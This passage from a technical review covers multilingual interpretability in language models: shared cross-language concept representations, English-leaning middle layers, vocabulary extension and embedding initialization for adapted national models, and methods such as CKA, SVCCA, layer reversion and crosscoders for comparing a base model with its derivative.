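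In a similar experiment with sums, they shifted the model's state from the English word "three" towards "two" while it was completing "4=1+". At the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to correct the total in over 90% of such cases. Later layers evidently use the shared representation, and can use it for further reasoning as well as for choosing a word.

### Moving a concept from one language to another

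Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model stores a word's meaning separately from its language. They used activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 7B was translating "book" from German into Italian in the first run, and "lemon" from French into Chinese in the second. The researchers copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second run, and repeated this for each layer.

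When Dumas and colleagues copied a state from layer 11 or earlier of the first run into the second, the second run still produced the Chinese word for lemon. With states from layers 12 to 16, it produced "limone", the Italian for lemon, and from layer 17 onward it produced "libro", the Italian for book. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since they note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

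This result has two possible explanations. The model may have a shared concept of a book, or it may have a German version of the concept and convert it directly into an Italian one. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same word from five prompts with different input and output languages, then substituted this average for the word's state in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the translation worse. But the model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the improvement came from combining languages. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was designed to be multilingual.

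This is the strongest evidence for shared concepts, because it relies on neither the logit lens nor a measure of similarity. Neither the five prompts nor the prompt that received the average contained English, so the shared part did not come from English text in the input. It might still lean towards English, because averaging would preserve any lean that the states for all five languages had in common.

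The experiment also covered only simple concepts, mostly things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, so the findings may not apply to moral or political ideas.

### Transfer neurons

A model with a shared space needs a way to move its internal state into that space and out again. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose that particular neurons do much of this. Type-1 transfer neurons move the state from a language's own region into the shared space, and Type-2 neurons move it from there to the output language's region.

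When Llama 3 8B was given the same questions in five languages, its representations of the languages began in separate regions, came together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. For Japanese and Korean at least, the middle-layer representations are similar to those of the other languages but not identical.

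To find the neurons, Tezuka and Inoue estimated the centre of each region by averaging states over many sentences. They then scored each neuron by how much its contribution, taken alone, brings the state closer to the target centre:

score = average over sentences of [closeness(h + c, centre) − closeness(h, centre)]

Here h is the state just before the feed-forward part, c is what the neuron adds to it, and closeness is cosine similarity. The search for Type-1 neurons covered layers 1 to 20 and used the average of the states for English sentences and their translations as the centre. The search for Type-2 neurons covered layers 21 to 32 and used the centre of the language's own region. The method therefore assumes that the shared space is centred on English, so it can't provide evidence for that claim.

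Switching off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons for a language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, sharply reduced the difference between translations and unrelated sentences. It also made the model's answers to factual questions worse. The table shows the effect on questions that Llama 3 8B had answered fairly well before. Answers are scored by their word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

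| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change with Type-1 neurons off | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change with random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The damage is real, but the explanation doesn't fit well with which languages suffered most. Dutch and Italian start closest to the shared space, so they should need the least help to reach it. Tezuka and Inoue use this closeness to explain why the two languages kept more of their similarity to English. Yet Dutch and Italian answers suffered most, and Korean answers hardly suffered at all. Perhaps the Type-1 neurons have a more general function that Dutch and Italian questions depend on. The comparison with random neurons can't rule this out, because the scoring favours neurons that change the state a lot, and a random neuron usually changes it little.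 A better control would be neurons that change the state as much as the Type-1 neurons do, but in another direction.

The two types also differ in how language-specific they are. The activity of the strongest Type-2 neurons depended clearly on the input language, and most of these neurons were in the final layer. The late language-specific neurons could therefore plausibly serve to move a finished result into the output language. Type-1 neurons were mostly not language-specific, except to some extent for Japanese. The Dutch and Italian Type-1 sets shared three-quarters of their combined neurons. LAPE would tend to miss neurons like these because they fire for several languages, which may be one reason it finds so few neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1.

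### Shared neurons during training and across releases

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied how sharing between languages develops during pretraining. They used copies of BLOOM saved at different points in training, mainly the 24-layer version with 560 million parameters. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy", they looked for the neurons whose activation best distinguished sentences containing the concept from sentences without it. They did this separately in each language, using machine translations of the same English sentences.

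Early in training, the neurons for a concept differed considerably between languages. By step 400,000, any two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, where two random sets would share almost none. The overlap grew most in layers 10 to 17. A simple classifier also became less accurate at identifying the input language from the states in these layers, though it remained accurate in the last ones. Riemenschneider and Frank explain these changes as compression, since a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test whether a model with more spare capacity would share less.

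They then activated the earthquake neurons they had found in Spanish text and had the model generate text from only a start-of-text marker. At training step 10,000, the model mostly wrote in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. Activating neurons found in Swahili text never produced Swahili. The switch to English may only show that the neurons no longer specify a language, even though it looks like a bias towards English. The model would then default to the most common languages in its training text, and English was the most common in BLOOM's.

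*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares finished models, covering 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. A neuron here is any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. It counts as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a threshold on all the sample text in that language, and as shared if it is related to all six languages. Within each family, newer models of similar size had more shared neurons relative to the rest.

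The shared neurons also became more important. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the average harm from removing one shared neuron with that from removing one of the others:

importance = (rise in perplexity ÷ number removed) for shared neurons, divided by the same quantity for exclusive neurons

In older models such as Llama 1 and the Qwen1.5 series, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing shared neurons did far more harm than removing exclusive ones. The ratio between these effects also rises if exclusive neurons come to matter less, and Chen and colleagues report that they do. The name "exclusive" is misleading because it covers every language-related neuron that isn't shared by all six languages, so a neuron that serves five of them counts as exclusive to each. The trend is also based on only a few generations per family, and newer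 models differ from older ones in many ways besides their languages.

Chen and colleagues also continued pretraining three Llama models, updating only selected neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the most developed shared neurons, training the exclusive ones raised scores on mathematics problems in five languages by an average of 4.0 points, while training the shared ones raised them by only 0.3. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons helped more, with a gain of 5.7 points compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. So a newer base model may have less to gain from changes to its shared parts, which would suit developers who want to leave those parts alone. But results for individual languages were noisy. The 3B model gained 6 points in German even when they trained randomly chosen neurons.

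### Neutral or leaning towards English?

All of this could be true of either a neutral space or an English-leaning one. In an English-leaning space, the representation of a flower would be closer to the English word than to the French or Chinese one, whatever language the model was processing, while in a neutral space it would be no closer to the English word than to the others. An English-leaning space could matter for adapted models, because the associations of English words might influence answers in other languages. Wendler et al. and Dumas et al. both suggest that biases could spread this way, but neither team tested it.

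Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the fullest case that the middle layers lean toward English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model before the word itself. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. The English equivalent often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it seldom did for words such as articles and prepositions. Aya's training covered the most languages and Gemma's the fewest, which suggests that training on a more varied mix reduces the lean toward English. The variety of languages doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Mixtral, which also appeared in French and German, languages that both models had learned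 well.

These percentages come from the lens, so they are open to the same objection as Wendler and colleagues' results. But Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics, such as animals, by adding a difference between states to a layer, much as Wu and colleagues had done with sentiment. Differences computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the space were neutral, differences from every language should have worked about equally well.

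This is the best evidence for an English lean that doesn't rely on the output matrix, but noise could also explain it. Models handle English better than other languages, so they may represent English sentences more consistently, which would make differences computed from them less noisy. Computing the differences from many more sentences in the other languages would test this. If English kept its advantage, noise would be an unlikely cause. Wu and colleagues found no clear advantage for English when they steered sentiment, so the effect may also depend on what one tries to change.

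In models trained mostly on English, including the Llama models that many builders adapt, the middle layers seem likely to represent meaning in a way closer to English than to other languages. But a representation shared across languages doesn't have to favor English, as Baichuan-2 and BLOOM show.

Another way to measure the lean toward English would be to use distinctions that English doesn't make. French, for example, has separate words for a river that flows into the sea ("fleuve") and one that flows into another river ("rivière"). If a model converted French into English concepts, its middle layers should tend to lose this difference, whereas a language-neutral space could keep it. The patching experiments didn't include such cases, but Dumas and colleagues suggest testing the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

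## What do a new vocabulary and new embeddings change?

The tokenizer of a model trained mostly on English often splits a Japanese word into fragments, which the model receives before its middle layers can represent the word in a form shared across languages. Some developers therefore add tokens for the new language before they continue pretraining. The adapted model then runs faster and costs less to run, but it usually isn't much more capable. It is also harder to compare with its base model, because the two split the same sentence into different tokens.

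### Why other languages take more tokens

Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, most of the new tokens are English words and parts of words. A character without its own token is split into bytes, and a Chinese character has three bytes while a Latin letter has one.

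Large vocabularies don't necessarily solve this. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) found that only 1,569 of the 131,072 entries in the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano contain characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same sentences in 111 languages. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English, and Odia about ten times as many, despite having a similar number of characters. A language's script predicted the problem better than the amount of text that exists in that language. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, but its tokenizer handled them far less efficiently than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't officially support.

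Text that needs more tokens is more expensive because companies charge by the token, and slower to generate because a model produces one token at a time. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that speakers of some languages pay up to five times as much as English speakers for comparable content. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. If a language needs four times as many tokens as English, only a quarter as much text fits, and attention compares about sixteen times as many pairs of positions to process the same passage.

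Fujii and colleagues report that Swallow's new vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in their Japanese corpus by 56.2% and made generation up to 78% more efficient. These figures are consistent only if the token count fell to 56.2% of its original size, since 1 ÷ 0.562 is about 1.78. A 56.2% reduction would have more than doubled the efficiency.

### Adding tokens step by step

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 entries contained no Japanese token longer than one character. To extend it, Fujii and colleagues split a sample of Japanese text into words and ran byte-pair encoding on it to get a new vocabulary of 16,000 entries. They then added 11,176 of these to Llama 2's vocabulary. They had also tried new vocabularies of 32,000 and 48,000 entries, but the size made no difference to Japanese scores.

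Each new token needs a row in the input matrix, which is its embedding, and another in the output matrix. The layers in between keep their size. For the 13-billion-parameter Swallow, with a width of 5,120, the addition comes to:

2 × 11,176 × 5,120 = 114,442,240 parameters

The new vocabulary adds about 57 million weights to each embedding matrix, enlarging each by more than a third. Together, the added weights make up only 0.9% of the whole model. This small share doesn't limit how much Swallow can differ from Llama 2, because its builders also trained all the other weights.

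The new embeddings need starting values, and the builders then have to decide which parameters to train. *Tik-to-Tok* (2023) recommends training the new embeddings first, with all other weights frozen to prevent forgetting, and then optionally training the whole model at a lower learning rate. For languages with little text, *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) instead sets the new embeddings, freezes them, and trains only the rest of the model. This choice affects any later comparison with the base model because it determines whether the embeddings adjust to the layers or the layers adjust to the embeddings.

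### How to choose the starting values

The simplest method is to pick random values. By default, the widely used Hugging Face software draws each new row from a narrow distribution around the average of all existing rows. The new tokens therefore start with almost identical embeddings, and training has to make them distinct.

Swallow's builders instead averaged the rows of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split the new token:

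e(new) = [e(piece₁) + … + e(pieceₙ)] ÷ n

This gives a sensible starting point when the pieces have their own meanings. It is less informative for a character like 猫 ("cat"), whose bytes also occur in many unrelated characters.

Other methods find existing tokens with related meanings and take a weighted average of their rows. WECHSEL finds them with word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together), which it aligns across languages with bilingual dictionaries. FOCUS uses no dictionaries; it measures similarity in one set of word vectors and averages only the closest tokens' rows. OFA uses multilingual word vectors and also compresses the embedding matrix.

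All of these can only recombine what the base model has already learned, which may be little for the new language. *Semantic Aware Linear Transfer by Recycling Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-lingual Transfer* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SALT, which uses embeddings from a second, much smaller model trained on the target language. For each new token, SALT finds the most similar tokens that are in both models' vocabularies. It fits a linear map from the small model's embeddings of those tokens to the large model's, then applies the map to the small model's embedding of the new token.

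Another option is to train a separate network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the embeddings. *HYPEROFA* (2025) does this so that new embeddings aren't limited to linear combinations of existing ones. Training a hypernetwork can take considerable compute. *TokAlign* (2025) reports that an earlier one, ZeTT, took 661 GPU hours to train for a model of only 2.8 billion parameters.

The table combines three comparisons. Joshi and colleagues added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron 3 Nano. Lee and colleagues replaced the whole vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B with a German, Arabic or Vietnamese one, keeping the embedding rows of tokens found in both vocabularies. In *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026) extended OLMo 3 7B to ten languages. The columns measure different things, so only values in the same column can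 be compared.

| Starting values | Hindi prediction loss after 50 training steps, lower is better (Joshi and colleagues) | Average score on multiple-choice tests in three languages (Lee and colleagues) | Questions about a passage, % exactly right (Soegeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, around the average row | 5.53 | 31.1 | – |
| Mean of the old pieces | 2.81 | – | 38.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, as in WECHSEL | 3.22 | – | – |
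| FOCUS | 3.28 | 30.3 | 38.4 |
| OFA | – | 30.9 | – |
| SALT | – | 32.7 | – |
| ZeTT | – | – | 31.7 |
| Old vocabulary kept | – | – | 30.7 |

Averaging the old pieces does surprisingly well for such a crude method. It clearly beat the more elaborate methods in Hindi and tied with FOCUS in the test on ten languages. On Gemma, FOCUS did worse than random values in all three of Lee and colleagues' languages. Joshi and colleagues may have put FOCUS at a disadvantage by using ready-made word vectors instead of training new ones as its inventors did. SALT came first in its own comparison, but that comparison didn't include averaging the old pieces, and all the average scores are fairly close to the score of about 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions.

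The starting values mainly determine how fast a model learns. On a Hindi knowledge test, Joshi and colleagues' best method, a refined version of averaging the pieces, led the random default by 25 points after 500 training steps and by 6.4 points after 3,500. With enough text, even poor starting values may be sufficient. *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a Llama 2 7B trained on 100 billion Japanese tokens with a new vocabulary and random embedding rows outperformed the same model with the old vocabulary. Copying over the old rows for shared tokens improved it further. The choice of starting values matters more for a language without billions of tokens to train on.

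The loss before training poorly predicts which method will do best. In Hindi, FOCUS started with a lower loss than the nearest-neighbour method, but after 50 steps its loss was slightly higher. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend a short trial run of each method.

### When builders keep the old tokenizer

Recent results support keeping the original vocabulary when the base model already handles the language tolerably and the extra speed isn't needed. Joshi and colleagues extended Nemotron 3 Nano's vocabulary, which cut the tokens per Hindi word by 36%, from 1.95 to 1.25, and shortened evaluation by about a quarter. After training on roughly 50 billion tokens, the extended model scored 63.8 on the Hindi test, against 63.6 for the model with the original vocabulary. In English it scored 74.4 against 74.8.

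New tokens can also make a model worse at writing. In Soegeng and colleagues' experiment, the version of OLMo 3 that kept its tokenizer was the best at translating from English into the ten new languages, scoring 37.9 on a measure of overlap with reference translations. The version with new tokens and averaged pieces scored 34.2, though it was better at answering questions about a passage. The researchers suspect that new tokens are undertrained because they have had far fewer training steps than the old ones. This might hurt writing more than reading, because writing requires the model to pick the right new token from thousands that have had little training.

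Scarce text is another reason to limit changes to the vocabulary. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger extensions need longer training, and that replacing a tokenizer entirely takes extensive training to keep the model from getting worse. There is also less to gain for widely used languages in Latin script, where Mehta and colleagues found that new tokens saved little. A tokenizer that can fall back to bytes can represent any text, so it can always be kept. *BLOOM+1* (2022) gave this as its reason for not extending BLOOM's vocabulary.

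Soegeng and colleagues propose a compromise called MATE, in which each new word permanently shares 87.5% of its embedding with its English translation. The model using MATE translated into the new languages about as well as the version with the old tokenizer, and answered 45% of reading comprehension questions correctly. But MATE biases the new vocabulary towards English. If the English word "family" or "duty" has cultural associations in its embedding, the Burmese word starts with most of them and can't fully lose them in training. The study's benchmarks measure translation, comprehension and knowledge, so they wouldn't reveal this effect.

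### Why different vocabularies complicate comparisons

Llama 2's tokenizer splits 猫 into three tokens, while a model with the character in its vocabulary represents it as one. In a sentence that begins with 猫, the second character would start at position 4 in Llama 2 and at position 2 in the other model. A researcher who compared the two models' states position by position would therefore be comparing states for different pieces of text.

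Neuron statistics have the same problem. A neuron might fire once for every Japanese character, on the character's last byte. If each character takes three tokens, the neuron's firing rate for Japanese is 33%. If each character becomes one token and the neuron still fires on each, the rate rises to 100%, while its rate for English stays the same. LAPE is calculated from these rates, so the neuron could be labeled more specific to Japanese than before, although it still responds to the same thing.

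Perplexity is misleading too, because it is an average per token. Suppose both models give 猫 a probability of 1/64 in some context. For the model that reads it as one token, the perplexity is 64. For the model that splits it into three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4, and it looks far better at an identical prediction. Joshi and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues therefore also report bits per byte:

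bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes in the text

Both models get 6 ÷ 3 = 2 bits per byte for 猫, as they should.

The logit lens is harder to correct. Zhong and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 13B with Swallow 13B, had to score Japanese words that take several tokens. At a given layer, they read off the probability of the word's first token, added that token to the prompt, read off the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on. The probability of the word is the product:

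P(word at layer i) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This allows any word to be scored, but a word may need one reading in Swallow and several in Llama 2. Each reading after the first also uses a prompt that already contains part of the answer.

The two output matrices also differ. Swallow's has extra rows, and training changed the old ones, so the lens could produce different words for the two models even if their middle layers produced the same state. Some of the Japanese that Zhong and colleagues found in Swallow's middle layers might therefore come from the new matrix rather than from changes in those layers. Decoding both models' states with each matrix would help separate these causes.

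Researchers can avoid some of the difficulties by comparing averages over whole sentences, or by using English text, which Swallow splits mostly as Llama 2 does. They could also split Japanese text the way Llama 2 does, since Swallow's vocabulary contains all of Llama 2's tokens. The token positions would then match, but Japanese text was rarely split that way in Swallow's own training.

### Do new embeddings reach the middle layers?

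New embeddings can change what the middle layers compute even if those layers' weights stay the same, because every layer works on a state that starts from the embedding. How much the middle layers' input changes depends on how the early layers process the new token.

Early layers put fragmented words back together, among other things. Mehta and colleagues show this with the name "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". They copied the model's internal state at each layer into a second prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it finds there. The model wrote "Lay" when given the state for "ay" from the first layer, and the whole name when given the state for "la" from the fifth. Further training can strengthen this ability. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that early layers assemble tokens more after fine-tuning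 on German, Arabic or Chinese, although the largest changes were in late layers.

A token for the whole word could make this work unnecessary. Tokens2Words, an existing method, takes the state from the earliest layer at which the model has assembled a word and converts it into an embedding for a new token. Mehta and colleagues tested it in fourteen languages, then trained only the embeddings, so every layer kept its original weights. On Qwen3, it beat random values, averages of the pieces' embeddings and FOCUS for most languages in non-Latin scripts, by around 20 points for several of them. It worked badly for languages that Qwen3 doesn't support, perhaps because the model had never learned to assemble their words properly. These results suggest that a good new embedding gives the middle layers roughly what they received before, with less work by the early layers. However, the test scores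 don't show how similar the middle-layer states were.

Older experiments also changed the embeddings alone. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) describes a 2020 method that relearned an English model's embeddings for another language and froze everything else. According to *Embedding structure matters* (2023), the result could compete with a model that had been multilingual from the start. So layers trained only on English could process another language without any change to their weights. But when *Embedding structure matters* tested this method on XLM-R, a multilingual model, with random new embeddings, the model always did much worse than the unmodified XLM-R. The paper attributes this partly to XLM-R keeping different scripts in different regions of its embedding space, which its frozen layers rely on. All these models predicted hidden words in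 a sentence instead of the next word, so the results may not carry over to Llama or Qwen.

In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) froze a 24-layer English model and trained its embeddings for another language, along with a small adapter in every layer. Under the logit lens, words of the new language were rare from the second layer until the last two. They then extended the vocabulary of the multilingual model mBERT to Amharic, Khmer, Odia and Santali. In its middle layers, the new languages already supplied up to 60% of the top ten tokens. A new vocabulary can evidently appear in the middle of a model whose own layers are frozen, but the adapters also changed the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed.

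Among national models, Swallow provides the closest thing to a controlled test of a new vocabulary, because Fujii and colleagues also trained a version that kept Llama 2's vocabulary. The version with the extended vocabulary was 5–15% worse at summarising. On question answering, the two differed by up to about 10%, and neither was consistently better across model sizes. Fujii and colleagues compared only the scores, so the middle layers could differ even where the results were similar. Both versions used the same base model and corpus, so comparing their layers would be the most direct way to see what the vocabulary changed. The comparison would not fully isolate the vocabulary, however, because the extended version's longer tokens meant it read more Japanese text in the same number of training tokens.

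## How can a base model and its derivative be compared from the inside?

After adaptation, a layer may have different weights, it may produce different internal states for the same text, or restoring the original layer may change the model's performance. A layer can change by one of these measures but not another, so two studies of the same derivative can disagree about which layers changed without either being wrong.

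### Weight differences

The simplest method is to subtract the base model's weights from the derivative's. To get one number per matrix, researchers usually take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and divide it by the norm of the base matrix:

relative change = ‖W(derivative) − W(base)‖ ÷ ‖W(base)‖

If the base matrix has a norm of 50 and the difference has a norm of 5, the relative change is 0.1. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) averages the relative change over the four attention matrices in each layer.

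The division matters because a norm grows with the number of entries. If training changes every weight by 0.001, the difference has a norm of 1 in a matrix of a million weights and 10 in a matrix of a hundred million. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the norms of the differences without dividing them, and the largest are in the embedding and output matrices. These are usually the biggest matrices in a model, so their size may explain part of the result.

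Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, instead averaged the absolute changes in each row of a matrix and counted the rows above a threshold, which was 0.000019 for a model fine-tuned on Japanese. By this measure, the feed-forward parts seemed unchanged before the last few layers. But the measure treats a row just below the threshold as unchanged, so training could have moved every row slightly.

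Two weight changes of equal size can also have very different effects, because a weight matters only when its input is nonzero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the first nonzero on most text and the second almost always zero. Adding 0.5 to the first input's weight changes the neuron's activation on most text, while adding 0.5 to the second's rarely changes it.

Some large weight changes don't affect a model's output for any input. Llama models multiply each neuron's activation by a second weighted sum, so doubling the weights in that sum and halving the neuron's output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, even though the relative changes in those weights are 1.0 and 0.5. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) removes such differences by bringing these weights to a standard scale before comparing how two copies of a model learn. Ordinary training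 is unlikely to produce a pure rescaling, but rescaling could account for part of a measured difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether the layers whose weights change most in training are also the ones whose representations change most. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models before and after training to improve reasoning. It found that different layers changed most on the two measures, with a median rank correlation of −0.014 between them. By contrast, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that both kinds of change were greatest in the later layers. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Neither study examined adaptation to a new language.

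### Representation similarity

A more direct method is to run both models on the same text and compare their internal states. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this by measuring whether sentences with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. Comparing the states number by number would be too strict, because two models can represent the same information in different directions.

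To compute linear CKA, a researcher takes one state per sentence from each model at a chosen layer, for example the average over the sentence's tokens, and subtracts the model's average state over all the sentences. Kᵢⱼ is then the dot product of the base model's states for sentences i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the derivative:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all of a model's states together or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score.

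A rotation that leaves CKA unchanged may still disrupt the rest of the model. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give the example of a direction that represents "yellow", which later layers read. If training rotates the direction and the later layers don't adjust, they no longer read it correctly, even though the information is still there. CKA could be 1 in this case, while the model has stopped recognising yellow things.

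CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which states vary most. Suppose a layer's states vary along two directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The first is identical in both models, but training has replaced the content of the second with something unrelated. The CKA score is then 10,000 ÷ 10,001, or 0.9999. The score can therefore stay high when a property changes completely, including one that affects moral judgments, if that property accounts for little of the variation.

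SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) gives such small directions more weight. Its first step keeps only the directions that account for most of the variation in each model, often 99%. The second step finds the direction in each model whose values across the sentences correlate most strongly with those of a direction in the other. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of the k correlations:

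SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) ÷ k

In the example, the two correlations are 1 and 0, so SVCCA gives 0.5 if it keeps both directions. But the first direction alone accounts for 100 ÷ 101 of the variance, just over 99%, so with the usual cut-off SVCCA drops the second direction and gives a score of 1.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) points out that SVCCA is unaffected by linear transformations. It therefore misses stretching as well as rotation. If adaptation made one direction ten times stronger, CKA would usually fall, but SVCCA would stay the same as long as its first step kept the same directions.

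Neither score identifies what has changed, and neither has a fixed threshold below which two layers count as different. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) addresses the lack of a threshold by comparing the divergence between differently trained models with the divergence between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The early layers diverged far more between the differently trained models than between the runs with different seeds. The study used models that predict hidden words, but the same comparison would work for models like Llama.

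### Reverting, swapping and interpolating layers

Similarity scores can't show whether a change in a layer affects what the model does. To test this, researchers can replace the layer's weights and measure performance. Ahuja and Blevins use a formula that covers both full and partial replacement of a group of layers G:

θ_G(α) = θ_G(base) + α × [θ_G(derivative) − θ_G(base)]

Here θ_G stands for all the weights in the group, and every other layer keeps the derivative's weights. Setting α to 0 restores the group's base weights, which is called layer reversion. Setting it to 1 leaves the derivative unchanged, and using values in between is called interpolation. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the derivative, an α of 0.25 makes it 0.225. Intermediate values help show whether performance changes steadily between the two models or gets worse partway, which could mean that the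 two sets of weights don't work well when combined.

Layer swapping combines two models trained from the same base. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a target language and another on mathematics in English. Their merged model takes its outer layers from the language model and its middle layers from the mathematics model, and it did better on mathematics in the target language than either of them. It can also have transition layers, which average the two models' weights:

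θ(transition) = [α(math) × θ(math) + α(language) × θ(language)] ÷ [α(math) + α(language)]

The best settings took the first three to five of the 32 layers, and at most the last two, from the language model. Transition layers made no significant difference. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to the short fine-tuning, which left the two models' internal states much alike, and they expect longer training to make transition layers necessary. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens is much longer than their fine-tuning on 30,000 to 40,000 examples, so swaps without transition layers may be less reliable for national models.

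Restoring layers can itself cause damage, because the layers of a model adapt to one another during training. A restored layer receives states from adapted layers before it and passes its output to adapted layers after it. Ahuja and Blevins's results suggest that this mismatch between restored and adapted layers can do harm. They measured translation with ChrF, a score out of 100 for how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. Restoring layers 27 to 32 of their model lowered the score by 18.5 points, but restoring layers 28 to 33 lowered it by only 8.0, although the two sets share five layers. Some of the difference may arise because layer 33, the model's last, kept its adapted weights in the first test but received the output of restored layers.

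*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* studied the benefit of a period of next-word training for models that otherwise learn by predicting hidden words. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during this period lowered a French model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%. The early layers were evidently needed for the benefit. But copying the trained early layers into a model without this training produced worse results than either original model. A failed transplant therefore doesn't show that the transplanted layers were unimportant.

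One remedy for mismatched layers is to let the combined model readjust. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that had switched languages, trained small parts of the transplanted layers for 2,000 steps to correct for rotated or shifted states. However, this extra training might itself restore some of the ability under study. Another option is to swap layers in both directions, as *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* did. If putting a group of the base model's layers into the derivative removes an ability, and putting the derivative's version of those layers into the base model adds it, mismatch is a much less likely explanation.

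Even a clear result applies only to the task tested. Reverting layers 10 to 15 improved Ahuja and Blevins's model on reading comprehension but lowered its translation score by 3.5 points. Someone who wanted to know which layers affect a model's answers to moral questions would have to revert layers and test the model on those questions.

### Comparing features with crosscoders

Crosscoders can give an idea of what has changed. Lindsey and colleagues introduced them as an extension of sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models. For a given text, feature j has a single activation fⱼ, but it has a separate direction dⱼ in each model:

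state in the base ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + constant

state in the derivative ≈ f₁d₁(derivative) + f₂d₂(derivative) + … + constant

Training reduces the errors of both approximations while keeping most activations at zero. In the original version, it does this by adding a penalty, fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(derivative)‖), for each feature. If a feature is useful for reconstructing only one model's state, its direction in the other model should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

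R = ‖d(base)‖ ÷ [‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(derivative)‖]

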